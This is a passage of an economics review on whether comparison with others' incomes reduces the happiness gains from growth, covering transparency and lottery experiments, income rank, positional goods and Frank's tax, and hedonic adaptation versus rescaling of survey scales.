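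That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Rich residents push up rents, so holding rents constant may remove part of the effect of living among rich people. Holding neighbours' ladder scores constant is even harder to justify, because if comparison makes people unhappy, it lowers the neighbours' scores too. The margin of error on the last metropolitan coefficient also allows for a comparison effect up to about half the size of the effect of own income.

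The exception was people with below-median incomes in poorer postcodes, who typically had about $18,000 a year. Their happiness fell as their postcode's income rose. With everything else held constant, the coefficient was −0.17, the same size as the coefficient on their own income. Comparison may therefore lower happiness most among the poorest people.

Other studies of small areas also disagree. Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that South Africans were happier when people in their local cluster of about 3,000 residents were richer, and that this mattered more than their own income. Abel Brodeur and Sarah Flèche found that people in eight American states were happier where their postcode was richer. But in one Massachusetts city, they found that people were less happy where their own street or block was richer, and at that distance people can see what their neighbours buy. All of these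 studies compare people who live in different places, and controls can't remove every difference between places.

### When people can see what others earn

A better approach is to change what people know about other people's incomes while leaving the incomes alone. Rents, schools and wages then stay the same, so they can't explain a change in happiness.

David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez ran an experiment at the University of California, where salaries are public but many employees didn't know that a website listed them. They emailed a random sample of employees directions to the site and later surveyed people who had and hadn't received the email. Among employees who earned less than the median for their unit and position, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and with the job. It didn't make better-paid employees more satisfied. If that holds elsewhere, comparisons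 do more harm than good overall, whereas in the standard model gains and losses are symmetric. However, the experiment measured satisfaction with pay and work, not with life.

#### Norway's online tax records

Norway provides evidence on a whole country. Its tax records have been public since the nineteenth century, but until newspapers put them online in autumn 2001, people could see them only by visiting a local office during a three-week period each year. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia 2019) describes how popular the online lists became. In a 2007 survey, about 40% of taxpayers said they had used them, mostly to look up relatives, friends and themselves. An app ranked people's Facebook friends by income. In 2014 the government began letting people see who had looked them up, and searches fell by 88%.

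If people care how their income compares with others', easier access to the lists should widen the happiness gap between rich and poor. Perez-Truglia used 48,570 responses from a survey of Norwegians that ran every two years from 1985 to 2013. Before 2001, the richest household was 0.31 standard deviations happier than the poorest. Afterwards the gap was 29% larger, at 0.40. The gap in life satisfaction grew by 21%, but the survey had asked about life satisfaction only once before 2001.

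Several checks suggest that the tax lists were responsible. The happiness gap had been stable for the 16 years before 2001. It grew only among people whose age, education and household made them likely to have internet access. In Germany, where nothing similar happened to tax records, the gap in life satisfaction hardly changed.

Average happiness did not change significantly. The richer half seem to have gained about as much as the poorer half lost. This matches the standard model's prediction but differs from the one-sided result in California.

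Perez-Truglia uses the increase to estimate how much of the link between income and happiness comes from comparison. If comparison played no part before 2001 and caused the whole increase afterwards, it accounts for 0.09 ÷ 0.40, or about 22%, of the link after 2001. He calls this a conservative lower bound, because people surely compared incomes before 2001 too. If comparison accounted for half of the link before 2001, its share afterwards would be 61%.

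The 22% is a less reliable minimum than it appears. The published p-value implies a range of about 8% to 33% from sampling error alone. The lists may also have affected people in ways other than comparison. Neighbours might have treated people better or worse once they knew their incomes, and newspapers reported that children from poorer families were bullied. The constant attention to money may have made income matter more to everyone. People's beliefs about their own position became only 8.5% more closely tied to their actual position, so learning where they stood probably explains only part of the change. People also filled in the questionnaires in the autumn, when the new lists came out and interest in them was greatest.

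### When neighbours receive money by chance

Disclosure changes what people know. To measure c itself, researchers need other people's incomes to rise for reasons unrelated to where they live, and lotteries come close to this.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode of about 19 households each week and gives cash to everyone there who has bought a ticket, with a new BMW as an extra prize. A 2011 study by Peter Kuhn and colleagues compared households in winning postcodes with households elsewhere. Among people without a ticket, those who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than the rest, so they had apparently noticed the winnings, but they reported no less happiness. This is only weak evidence against a comparison effect, because the winners didn't report more happiness either, even though the prize was worth about eight months' income. If the study couldn't detect a benefit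 from winning, it would probably also miss a smaller harm to the people next door.

Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found the opposite in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave cash to randomly chosen poor households. Life satisfaction fell as neighbours became richer, especially among people who had received nothing. The harm from neighbours' transfers was larger than the benefit of one's own, which would put c above b.

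But these were small villages where everyone could see who had received money, and the charity had passed over other poor families. Some of the dissatisfaction may have been a response to that unfairness, which a neighbour's ordinary pay rise would not provoke. Together, the two studies show that other people's good luck can make people less happy, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a growing economy.

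### The Finnish experiment

Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, designed an experiment to compare the effects of several reference groups, which few earlier experiments had done. In the summer of 2021 they invited 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to an online survey, and 6,642 started it. Statistics Finland supplied each person's actual income after tax and benefits.

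Participants first guessed what percentage of people had a lower income than they did in each of five groups: all Finnish adults, people in the same municipality, people born in the same year, people with the same level of education and people in the same occupation. They could win €5 for a correct guess. The researchers then told some participants their true position in one of these groups, chosen at random, let others choose which position to learn, and told the remaining participants, the controls, nothing. Everyone then used sliders to rate their satisfaction with their income, their life and other things.

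About 90% of participants underestimated their position among all Finns, and about 70% underestimated it within their occupation. Across the whole sample, the average underestimate of position among all Finns was 22 percentage points. The news was therefore good for most participants.

The analysis depends on how surprising the news was. In a simplified form, the regression is

satisfaction = β₀ + β₁ × error + β₂ × told + β₃ × (told × error) + other terms

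where "error" is a person's guess minus their true position, and "told" is 1 for people who learned that position and 0 for the control group. In the control group, people who overestimated their position were more satisfied with their income, so β₁ is positive. If beliefs about position really cause satisfaction, correcting the error should undo this, and β₃ should be negative.

This happened in the four narrower groups. People who overestimated their position among people with the same education by 10 points were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with their income than people who guessed correctly. Learning the truth reduced that difference by about 0.10. The table shows the additional rise in satisfaction from learning the truth for every 10 points by which people had underestimated their position.

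| Group in which people learned their position | Income satisfaction (standard deviations) | Life satisfaction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Same level of education | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Same birth year | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Same municipality | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Same occupation | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All Finnish adults | 0.00 | 0.00 |

#### Income satisfaction and life satisfaction

All four effects on income satisfaction in the narrower groups are statistically significant, although the one for municipality just misses the usual threshold after a correction for the number of tests. The only significant effect on life satisfaction is the one for occupation, and it is no longer significant after the correction. When Xu and colleagues pooled all five groups to get a more precise estimate, they found a significant effect on life satisfaction, but it was smaller than the effects on the income measures.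 They found no effect on job satisfaction or on the sense that one's job is meaningful.

A smaller effect on life satisfaction than on income satisfaction makes sense, since income is only one of the things people consider when they judge their lives. It also fits Luttmer's finding that neighbours' earnings affect happiness mainly by changing satisfaction with material things. A study that measures only satisfaction with pay will overstate how much comparisons matter to people's lives. But the Finnish estimates for life satisfaction are imprecise, and in some groups the effect could be as large as on income satisfaction.

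#### Narrow groups and the nation

A joint test rejected the hypothesis that all five groups had the same effect on income satisfaction, mainly because the national group differed from the others. Participants were also less interested in the national group. Of the 1,800 who could choose which position to learn, 45% chose their position within their occupation and fewer than 6% chose their position in the whole country. If narrow groups matter more, studies that use national income as the reference income, or national rank as Perez-Truglia did, may understate the effect of comparison.

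People may still care about their national position. Being told where they ranked nationally raised income satisfaction by about 0.18 standard deviations even among people who had guessed correctly, and the size of the surprise made no further difference. The researchers had expected no effect on people who already knew the truth. People may react to good news about their national position without much regard to how good it is. Nine in ten people had underestimated their position, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of bad news.

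For the same reason, the experiment can't settle whether bad news hurts more than good news helps, as it seemed to in California. The researchers found little sign of such a difference, but few participants received bad news.

#### What people did afterwards

Some effects went beyond survey answers. Participants could give part of their payment to charity, and among those who gave, people who learned that they ranked higher than they thought in their birth year, municipality or country gave more. In the income registers, people who learned that they ranked lower than they thought in their occupation earned more in 2021, perhaps because they asked for a raise. That result was significant in only one of the five groups and had weakened by 2022, so it may be a coincidence.

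Participants rated their satisfaction within minutes of hearing the news, and nobody asked them again. The effect did not shrink when the satisfaction questions came later in the survey, but that doesn't show whether it lasted into the following month. Spending several minutes on income rank may also make people think about it more than they usually do. The researchers changed only people's beliefs about their position, so the results show that such beliefs affect satisfaction but can't be converted into a value of c.

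### How large the effect looks

Perez-Truglia also calculated the ratio of c to b from five earlier studies. Three of them relate people's happiness to the incomes of people around them or similar to them: the published version of Luttmer's study, one by Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell in Germany and one by Clark, Senik and Yamada in Japan. In the other two, by Johansson-Stenman and colleagues in Sweden and by Yamada and Sato in Japan, people made hypothetical choices between a higher absolute income and a higher income relative to others.

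| Evidence | Share of income's benefit that comes from comparison |
|---|---|
| Happiness regressions, United States | 82% |
| Happiness regressions, Japan | 53% |
| Happiness regressions, Germany | 50% |
| Hypothetical choices, Japan | 46% |
| Hypothetical choices, Sweden | 35% |
| Online tax records, Norway | at least 22%, on Perez-Truglia's assumptions |

The studies with the largest estimates have the weakest designs. The American estimate of 82% deserves the least confidence, because Ifcher and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a far larger American sample, and that effect disappeared once they held local rents constant. The hypothetical choices avoid the problem of rents and services, but they show what people think they would want rather than how they would feel.

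The randomised studies are the most convincing evidence that comparison matters. In California and Finland, learning about other people's pay changed how satisfied people were with their own, even though nothing else about their lives had changed. The randomised studies provide much less evidence about life satisfaction, which is what the Easterlin paradox is about. Only the Dutch and Kenyan studies randomly changed other people's money. The Dutch study found no effect on happiness, while the Kenyan study found a very large one.

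It seems most plausible that comparison cancels between a fifth and a half of the effect of own income on life satisfaction in rich countries, though the evidence doesn't rule out a higher share. With a coefficient of 0.40 on own income, doubling everyone's income would then add between 0.14 and 0.22 points on a 0–10 scale, compared with 0.28 if people didn't compare at all. If the share were 82%, doubling would add 0.05. Cancelling a fifth to a half would make growth less valuable than individual pay rises suggest, but not worthless. For growth to bring no long-run gain at all, c would have to be as large as b, and among these studies only the Kenyan one points to an effect that large.

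## Rank, social status and goods valued for position

Most studies of relative income compare a person's income with an average, such as what neighbours or colleagues typically earn. But people may care more about how many others earn more than they do, or about whether other people respect them. Researchers sometimes call any of these "status", although each can change while the others stay the same.

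Suppose five people live on a street and Carla has the third-highest income. Her rank is the share of her neighbours who earn less than she does, which is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

| Situation | Incomes (thousands) | Carla's income ÷ the average | Carla's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10, 20, **30**, 40, 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Carla gets a raise | 10, 20, **39**, 40, 100 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| Instead, the richest neighbour loses half his income | 10, 20, **30**, 40, 50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

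In both cases Carla's income rises relative to the average, but she doesn't overtake anyone. A raise to 41,000 would have taken her past the next neighbour and raised her rank to 0.75. Neither number measures what the neighbours think of her, such as whether they seek her advice or avoid her.

### Income rank

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested whether rank predicts life satisfaction better than income does. They used 86,679 answers that about 12,000 British adults gave between 1997 and 2004, on a scale from 1 to 7. They adjusted household incomes for household size and local living costs, and then ranked people within each year:

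rank = (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of people and i is a person's position counted from the bottom, so the poorest person has a rank of 0 and the richest a rank of 1.

Income rank and log income each predicted satisfaction when entered in the regression alone. The richest person was 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the poorest, and a one-unit rise in log income went with a rise of 0.10. With both in the same regression, the coefficient on rank was 0.30 and the one on log income was almost exactly zero. Ranking people within their region, their age group, or their sex and level of education gave similar results. The group's average income added nothing once rank was in the regression.

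If only rank matters, economic growth can't raise average satisfaction, because the average rank is always 0.5. The theory also offers another explanation for why extra money seems to do less for the rich. Most incomes are towards the bottom of the range, so a poor person who gains £1,000 overtakes many more people than a rich person who gains the same amount.

But the statistical case for replacing income with rank is weak. Within one country and year, anyone with a higher income also has a higher rank, so the test only compares how well two similar curves fit. Together with the other circumstances, rank explained 8.38% of the variation in satisfaction and log income explained 8.26%. Misreporting could account for some of that difference, because someone who wrongly reports almost no income gets an extremely low log income but a rank only slightly below that of other poor people. When Boyce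 and colleagues followed the same people over time, rank still predicted satisfaction better than income did, but its coefficient fell to 0.06.

Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, tried to separate income from income rank by pooling data on more than 90,000 people from 109 countries in the Gallup World Poll. The correlation between income and rank averages 0.97 within a country but is only 0.50 in the pooled data, because the same income can rank near the top in a poor country and near the bottom in a rich one. Moving from the bottom to the top of the national ranking was associated with a rise of 0.97 points on the Cantril ladder, while the coefficient on log income was 0.07 and not significant. Rank also predicted feelings better than income did, so the ladder's wording can't fully explain the link between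 rank and well-being.

Two of the paper's checks weaken this result. The main regression controlled for several features of each country, including health spending, which a high national income helps pay for. Without those controls, absolute income mattered too. When the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, rank was no longer significant. They suggest this is because people compare the unadjusted incomes they can see and talk about. That may be right, but the British study found its effect with adjusted incomes, so the two results don't fit together well.

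A pure rank model also implies that the size of the gap is irrelevant. A neighbour on $50,000 would be no worse for someone on $20,000 than one on $30,000. After a penalty for complexity, this simple model fitted best in 79 of the 88 countries where Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested it. Fonseca and Moro-Egido (2025), in *The Role of Proximity in Social Income Dynamic Comparisons*, found that people's well-being rose when they overtook peers who had been richer, as the rank theory predicts, but the effects were significant only where the income differences were substantial.

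The evidence is similarly divided on whether people compare themselves mostly with those above them. In Britain, the model fitted best when each person above counted 1.75 times as much as each person below. Carla's rank would then be 2 ÷ (2 + 1.75 × 2), or 0.36 instead of 0.5. Across the 88 countries, the average weight on people above was 1.55, but in 55 of them it was not significantly different from 1, and the estimates were inconsistent from year to year.

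None of these studies changed anyone's rank at random, so they can't show that rank causes satisfaction. The Finnish experiment told randomly chosen people their rank, which makes it better evidence about causation, though more for satisfaction with income than with life.

Income rank seems to matter less where civic engagement, which covers volunteering and helping others, is higher. In the 109-country study, the coefficient on income rank was 1.69 at the lowest level of engagement and 0.34 at the highest. This may be because people who help their neighbours have a social standing that doesn't depend on pay.

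### Respect from people one knows

Sociometric status is psychologists' term for the respect and admiration a person has in a face-to-face group, such as a workplace or a circle of friends. It differs from socioeconomic status, which usually means income, education and occupation. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011), a working paper that *Psychological Science* published in 2012, compared the two in four studies.

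In one, 80 members of American student groups, such as sororities, rated how much respect each fellow member had. The researchers combined these ratings with the members' ratings of themselves and the number of leadership posts they had held. A difference of one standard deviation on this index went with a difference of 0.35 standard deviations in well-being. For family income relative to the rest of the group, the figure was 0.02. (Students may not know or care much what each other's parents earn.)

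An online survey of 315 Americans examined why respect might matter for happiness. The coefficient on self-rated respect fell from 0.30 to 0.15 when the researchers held constant how powerful people felt in their groups, and to 0.09 when they held constant how accepted people felt instead. Respect may therefore help because it brings influence and belonging. But cheerful people may feel more accepted, and may earn more respect because they are pleasant company.

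Another of the studies followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after it. Their typical household income rose from the $35,001–50,000 band to the $75,001–100,000 band, but their average life satisfaction hardly changed, from 5.07 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Those who felt more respected at work than they had among their classmates tended to have become happier. But the students judged their own status each time, so a good or bad year could have affected their ratings of both status and life satisfaction.

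Only the remaining study, by Anderson and colleagues, was an experiment. The researchers asked 228 people to compare themselves with someone at the top or bottom of a ladder, which represented respect and influence for some participants and wealth, education and job status for others. On the respect ladder, people who compared themselves with someone at the bottom then reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with someone at the top. On the other ladder, the comparison made no difference to well-being, although it changed people's view of their own position about as much.

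This is causal evidence about the effect of thinking about respect for a few minutes, since nobody gained or lost any actual respect. Imagining a person whom everyone ignores might improve someone's mood, but that doesn't show how years of respect from colleagues would affect their happiness.

### Self-rated status and response style

*The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being* (Tan, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of objective and self-rated status. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, and covers 357 studies of more than 2.3 million people. The most common self-rating uses another ladder, whose top rung stands for people with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs in the country. It therefore measures perceived position in society rather than respect among friends.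 *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) found two separate factors in how people rate their status, one for comparisons with those around them and one for comparisons with society at large.

| Measure of status | Correlation with happiness or life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.12 |
| All objective measures | 0.16 |
| Position on the status ladder | 0.22 |
| Perceived social class | 0.20 |
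| All self-rated measures | 0.22 |

Income predicts happiness as strongly as people's own rating of their status on a ladder does. Objective status is a weaker predictor than self-rated status overall because it also includes education, which predicts happiness less well.

Self-ratings also have an advantage that has nothing to do with status. A person who likes to give high numbers will give them for both status and happiness. Suppose that true status and true happiness are unrelated, and that each has a standard deviation of 2 points. Everyone then adds a personal tendency, r, to both answers:

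reported status = true status + r

reported happiness = true happiness + r

If r has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between the answers is the variance of r divided by the total variance, 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.20. This is nearly all of the 0.22 in the table. Mood or a generally rosy view of oneself could produce the same pattern. Reported income is less prone to this problem because most people state a figure rather than a judgement.

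Tan and colleagues could check for response style in only 12 samples, which also had measures of optimism, self-esteem or positive feelings. Holding those constant reduced the correlation between self-rated status and well-being from 0.31 to 0.25. Response style may therefore explain only part of the link, although optimism is an imperfect measure of how someone uses a scale. The adjustment could also remove some of the real effect of status, if higher status makes people optimistic. Ratings by other people guard against response style better, so the study of student groups is more informative than its size suggests, even though its index included self-ratings.

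### From Veblen to Frank

If people care about their social standing, they will spend some of their money trying to improve it. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described conspicuous consumption, which is buying expensive things to display wealth. On this view, people value a silver spoon partly because others can't afford one.

The British economist Fred Hirsch named the wider category "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, his child explains that a positional good may owe its value to status, like the shiniest car on the street, or to a practical advantage, like a qualification that gets its holder a job. If employers hire the best-qualified applicant and everyone spends another year at university, the same people get the same jobs a year later. Hirsch compared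 this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

Robert Frank, an American economist, treated the importance of position as a matter of degree. Almost any good can be compared with other people's, but position may matter more for houses than for holidays. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he asks readers to choose between two worlds. In World A they could buy a house 10% larger than in World B and 10% more of other goods, such as restaurant meals, but they would rank lower. Standard economic theory implies that everyone should choose A.

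Many people say they would accept a lower income if it meant earning more than others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in vacation time.

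The blog Healthcare Economist objects that people with twice everyone else's income would have more buying power. The question ruled this out by specifying the same prices in both worlds, but respondents may not have believed it. It could hardly be true of houses in the best locations, since their number is limited and the highest bidders get them. Some of those who chose $50,000 may have wanted what a high position buys rather than the position itself.

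Later surveys broadly agree about which goods are positional. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a Swedish study in which income and cars were highly positional, and leisure and car safety were not. It also quotes a study in which houses and cars were more positional than vacations and insurance, though position still mattered considerably for vacations and insurance.

### The arms race and Frank's tax

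These differences between goods can lead people to spend too much on the positional ones. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bo, own ordinary cars, and either could buy a luxury car by working on Saturdays. In this invented example, losing those Saturdays lowers the buyer's well-being by 2 units, and the new car's comfort raises it by 1. Having the better car of the two adds 3 units, and having the worse one takes away 3.

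| | Bo keeps his car | Bo buys a luxury car |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her car** | Ann 0, Bo 0 | Ann −3, Bo +2 |
| **Ann buys a luxury car** | Ann +2, Bo −3 | Ann −1, Bo −1 |

If Bo keeps his car, Ann gains 2 by buying. If he buys, she loses 1 by buying and 3 by not buying. Each is better off buying whatever the other does, so both buy and both lose 1. They would both prefer to keep their old cars and their Saturdays, but neither can bring that about alone. Countries in an arms race have the same problem.

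The race depends on cars being more positional than free time. If having more free time than one's neighbour also added 3 units, and having less took away 3, the two comparisons would cancel out. Ann would then lose 1 by buying, whatever Bo did, and both would stay at home on Saturdays.

Economists call a harm that one person's choice imposes on others an externality, and their usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Each car purchase leaves the neighbour 3 units worse off. With a tax of that size, Ann would get −1 from buying and 0 from keeping her old car if Bo kept his, or −4 from buying and −3 from keeping it if he bought. Neither would buy, so neither would pay the tax. If the new car's comfort were worth 2.5 units, more than the lost Saturdays, both would still buy, because the tax removes only the incentive to get ahead of the neighbour.

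A government can't measure how positional each good is, so Frank proposes a progressive tax on a household's total spending. Each household would report its income and savings, subtract its savings and an allowance from its income, and pay tax on the rest at rates that rise with spending. A family that earned $100,000, saved $20,000 and had an allowance of $30,000 would pay tax on $50,000. Frank expects the rich to build smaller mansions and hardly miss the extra space, because other mansions would be smaller too.

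One objection is that the evidence is too weak to justify such a tax. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to questions like Solnick and Hemenway's depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The first point is fair, because hypothetical choices are poor evidence of how strongly people feel. But actual choices are weaker evidence than the paper supposes, because, as Luttmer pointed out, purchases don't reveal envy.

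The tax might also be poorly targeted. It falls on dental care and safer cars as well as on mansions, and people could still compete through job titles or the size of their savings. Most of the happiness research concerns other people's income rather than their spending, and a consumption tax would leave differences in pre-tax income visible. If competition for status also makes people work harder or invent things that benefit others, discouraging it has a drawback that the car example leaves out.

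Other critics ask why the state should treat envy as a harm. On their view, someone upset by a neighbour's new car has no more claim against her than someone upset by her religion. Frank answers that much of the damage is practical. When other parents bid up the price of houses near good schools, a family that doesn't match their bids sends its children to a worse school, even if it doesn't care what the neighbours think. This reply works well for houses and qualifications but less well for cars and watches.

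### Whether position matters more in rich countries

Hirsch predicted that position would become more important as countries grew richer. Once most people have enough food and shelter, more of what they want is scarce because others want it too. If he was right, growth does less for happiness the longer it continues.

The prediction doesn't follow from theory alone. As people get richer, the benefit of ordinary consumption may fall faster than the benefit of status, but prices also change. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, shows that the price changes can more than outweigh the first effect. Intuitively, getting ahead of the neighbours costs more when they have more to spend.

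In *On relative income and life satisfaction*, Graafland (2025) tested the prediction that relative income affects life satisfaction more in rich countries than in poor ones, using data from 101 countries in the Integrated World Values Survey. He found the opposite, and also found that absolute income affected life satisfaction more in rich countries. The result held when he split the countries into four income groups and when he measured relative income in other ways.

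An earlier study of the same family of surveys had supported Hirsch. Davis and Wu (2019), in *The Taste for Status in International Comparison*, analysed about 137,000 answers from the years 1990 to 2014. They compared each person's income with the average for people of the same sex, age group, region and type of area, urban or rural. On average, the harm from a rise in peers' income was 40% as large as the benefit of an equal rise in one's own. That share rose steeply with national income, as their coefficients imply:

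| National income per head | Effect of own income | Effect of peers' income | Second effect as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,163 | +0.24 | 0.00 | 0% |
| $10,000 | +0.19 | −0.08 | 42% |
| $35,895 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 100% |

The effects are in points on a 1-to-10 life satisfaction scale, for one step on a ten-step income scale. Above about $36,000 per person, people would gain nothing if everyone's income rose together.

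The two studies also disagree about culture. Davis and Wu found that relative income mattered more in individualist countries, but Graafland found that it mattered less. He also found that it mattered less where people trust each other, and more where incomes are unequal.

The way the surveys record income may be part of the reason. Respondents choose one of ten income groups for their own country instead of stating an amount, so "own income" is already close to a position in the national distribution. A step up that scale is worth far more money in Norway than in Nigeria. Any division into absolute and relative income therefore depends on how the researcher converts the steps into money.

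Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report in their results that income rank mattered more in lower-income countries, but in their discussion that it mattered somewhat less there. Other evidence doesn't settle which is correct. In the meta-analysis, the link between the status ladder and well-being did not reliably change with national wealth, while perceived social class mattered less in richer countries.

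Graafland's study covers nearly twice as many countries as Davis and Wu's, so the evidence leans slightly against Hirsch. Position might also matter more to the poor because, where land, clean water or places at a decent school are scarce, a family's income relative to its neighbours' may decide whether it gets them. Growth can relieve that kind of scarcity by supplying more schools and pipes, but it can't give more people the best view of a lake.

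## Whether people adapt or change how they use the scale

Average answers to happiness questions can stay flat for decades while people's lives improve. One explanation is that people get used to better lives and end up no happier than before, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation or the hedonic treadmill. Another, called rescaling, is that people do become happier but grade their lives more strictly, so a 7 today stands for more happiness than a 7 did in 1960. Adaptation would mean that economic growth has done little for happiness in rich countries, whereas rescaling would mean that happiness has risen a lot without the increase showing up in surveys.

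### Why both explanations fit

The two explanations differ in where people's standards enter, as Prati and Senik (2026) set out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* Write c(t) for a person's circumstances in year t and s(t) for the standard she has come to expect. If h is latent happiness and f is the reporting function, then

adaptation: answer = f( h(c(t), s(t)) )

rescaling: answer = f( h(c(t)), s(t) )

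If people adapt, the same income makes them less happy once they expect more, so the function that turns circumstances into happiness changes. Economists who write about adaptation call this function utility, in Bentham's sense of felt pleasure. If people rescale, meaning they change how they use the survey scale, this function stays the same and only the reporting function, which turns happiness into a survey answer, changes.

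In this invented example, people simply subtract the standard, either from how they feel or from the number they give.

| | 1960 | 1985 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Standard | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Latent happiness if people adapt | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Latent happiness if people rescale | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Survey answer in either case | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who adapts feels 6 throughout and reports 6. Someone who rescales feels 10 by 2010 but still reports 6, because she takes off 4 points for her higher standard. Repeating the survey every year would not tell them apart, and real people may do some of both.

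### Evidence that people adapt

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) provides the most famous evidence for adaptation. It compared 22 major lottery winners with a comparison group of 22 people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in everyday events.

The accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group, though later writers often cite the study as proof that people get used to almost anything. The victims' average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. This surprised the researchers, but they thought these results gave the theory less support.

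The lottery result is weak because the study was small. With 22 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations. In Norway before 2001, the happiness gap between the richest and poorest households was only about half that size. The far larger Swedish lottery study found benefits that lasted for many years.

Panel studies are more informative because they have ratings from before and after an event. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people who became disabled recovered only part of their lost life satisfaction. Richard Lucas and colleagues found in fifteen years of German data that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully return to their earlier satisfaction, even after they found new work.

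Adaptation to income may go further. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, studied 7,812 West Germans between 1984 and 2000. They related each person's life satisfaction to income in the same year and in each of the four years before:

satisfaction = 0.23·y(t) − 0.04·y(t−1) − 0.07·y(t−2) − 0.06·y(t−3) + 0.02·y(t−4) + other terms

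Here y is the logarithm of household income. A lasting rise in income affects satisfaction through only the first term in the first year, but through all five terms after four years, and their coefficients add up to 0.08. Doubling someone's income would raise satisfaction by 0.16 points at first and by about 0.06 points after four years, so almost two-thirds of the gain disappears.

Status was measured by the prestige of a person's occupation, on an international scale from 1 to 90, and its effect on happiness did not fade over time. The table gives coefficients from regressions that included both income and prestige.

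| | First year | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with four earlier years | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Income, with three earlier years | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Job prestige, with four earlier years | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Job prestige, with three earlier years | 0.11 | 0.10 |

This contrast could help explain the Easterlin paradox. Richer people might be happier than poorer ones because they tend to have more respected jobs, while the benefit of general income growth wears off. But income and prestige are only weakly correlated in these data, at 0.24.

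The evidence that income's effect disappears is also fragile. The long-run effect was not significantly different from zero when the regression included four earlier years, but it was significant when the regression included only three. The difference between adaptation to income and adaptation to prestige was significant only at the 7% level. Women, employees and supporters of left-wing parties adapted to income, while men, the self-employed and supporters of right-wing parties showed little sign of doing so.

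All these studies rely on survey answers, so rescaling could produce the same results as adaptation. Four years after a pay rise, a German worker might still feel as happy as she did in the first month but give a lower score because her idea of a 10 has risen.

### How memories could reveal a changed scale

Researchers can look for rescaling by asking people to rate an earlier period of their lives on the scale they use now. In the invented example, suppose someone who rescales is asked in 2010 about her life in 1985. She remembers feeling 8, subtracts her current standard of 4, and answers 4. This is 2 points lower than the 6 she answered in 1985, which equals the rise in her standard.

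Easterlin explained such gaps differently. He thought people remember their past circumstances rather than their past feelings, and judge those circumstances by today's standard. Someone who adapts would then remember circumstances of 8, subtract 4 and also answer 4. A retrospective question therefore reveals rescaling only if people remember how they felt.

Prati and Senik assume that people remember this, at least partly. Their method allows for changes in both the level of happiness a score represents and the difference in happiness that one point represents.

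1. **Current answers.** The reporting function is answer = (h − k) ÷ d. Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has risen since the first survey, and d is the length of a step compared with its original length. If latent happiness is 8, raising k from 0 to 2 lowers the answer to 6, while raising d from 1 to 1.1 lowers it to 7.3.
2. **Recalled answers.** People rate the previous period on the current ruler, with an average memory error m, so recalled answer = (previous h − k) ÷ d − m.
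3. **The change in happiness.** Subtracting one equation from the other removes k and gives h = previous h + d × (answer − recalled answer − m).
4. **Two versions.** The data can't identify both k and d. One version assumes that the scale only shifts, so d stays at 1. The other assumes that it only stretches, so k stays at 0, and then h = previous h × answer ÷ (recalled answer + m).
5. **The series.** Repeating the calculation for each period links the changes together, starting from the first survey's average.

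To estimate m, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to place themselves on the Cantril ladder in January 2024. Two weeks later, they asked the same people where they had stood at the time of the first survey. The recalled answers were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. People's standards had presumably not changed in that time, so Prati and Senik attribute the whole difference to memory.

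They then assume that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found no difference in the average error. This gives the assumption only limited support, because people can look up or work out their past income.

### The corrected American series

The longest series begins with Hadley Cantril's original interviews from 1959 and continues with Gallup surveys up to 2008. People rated their current lives on the ladder and said where they had stood five years before. Prati and Senik grouped the surveys into ten five-year periods.

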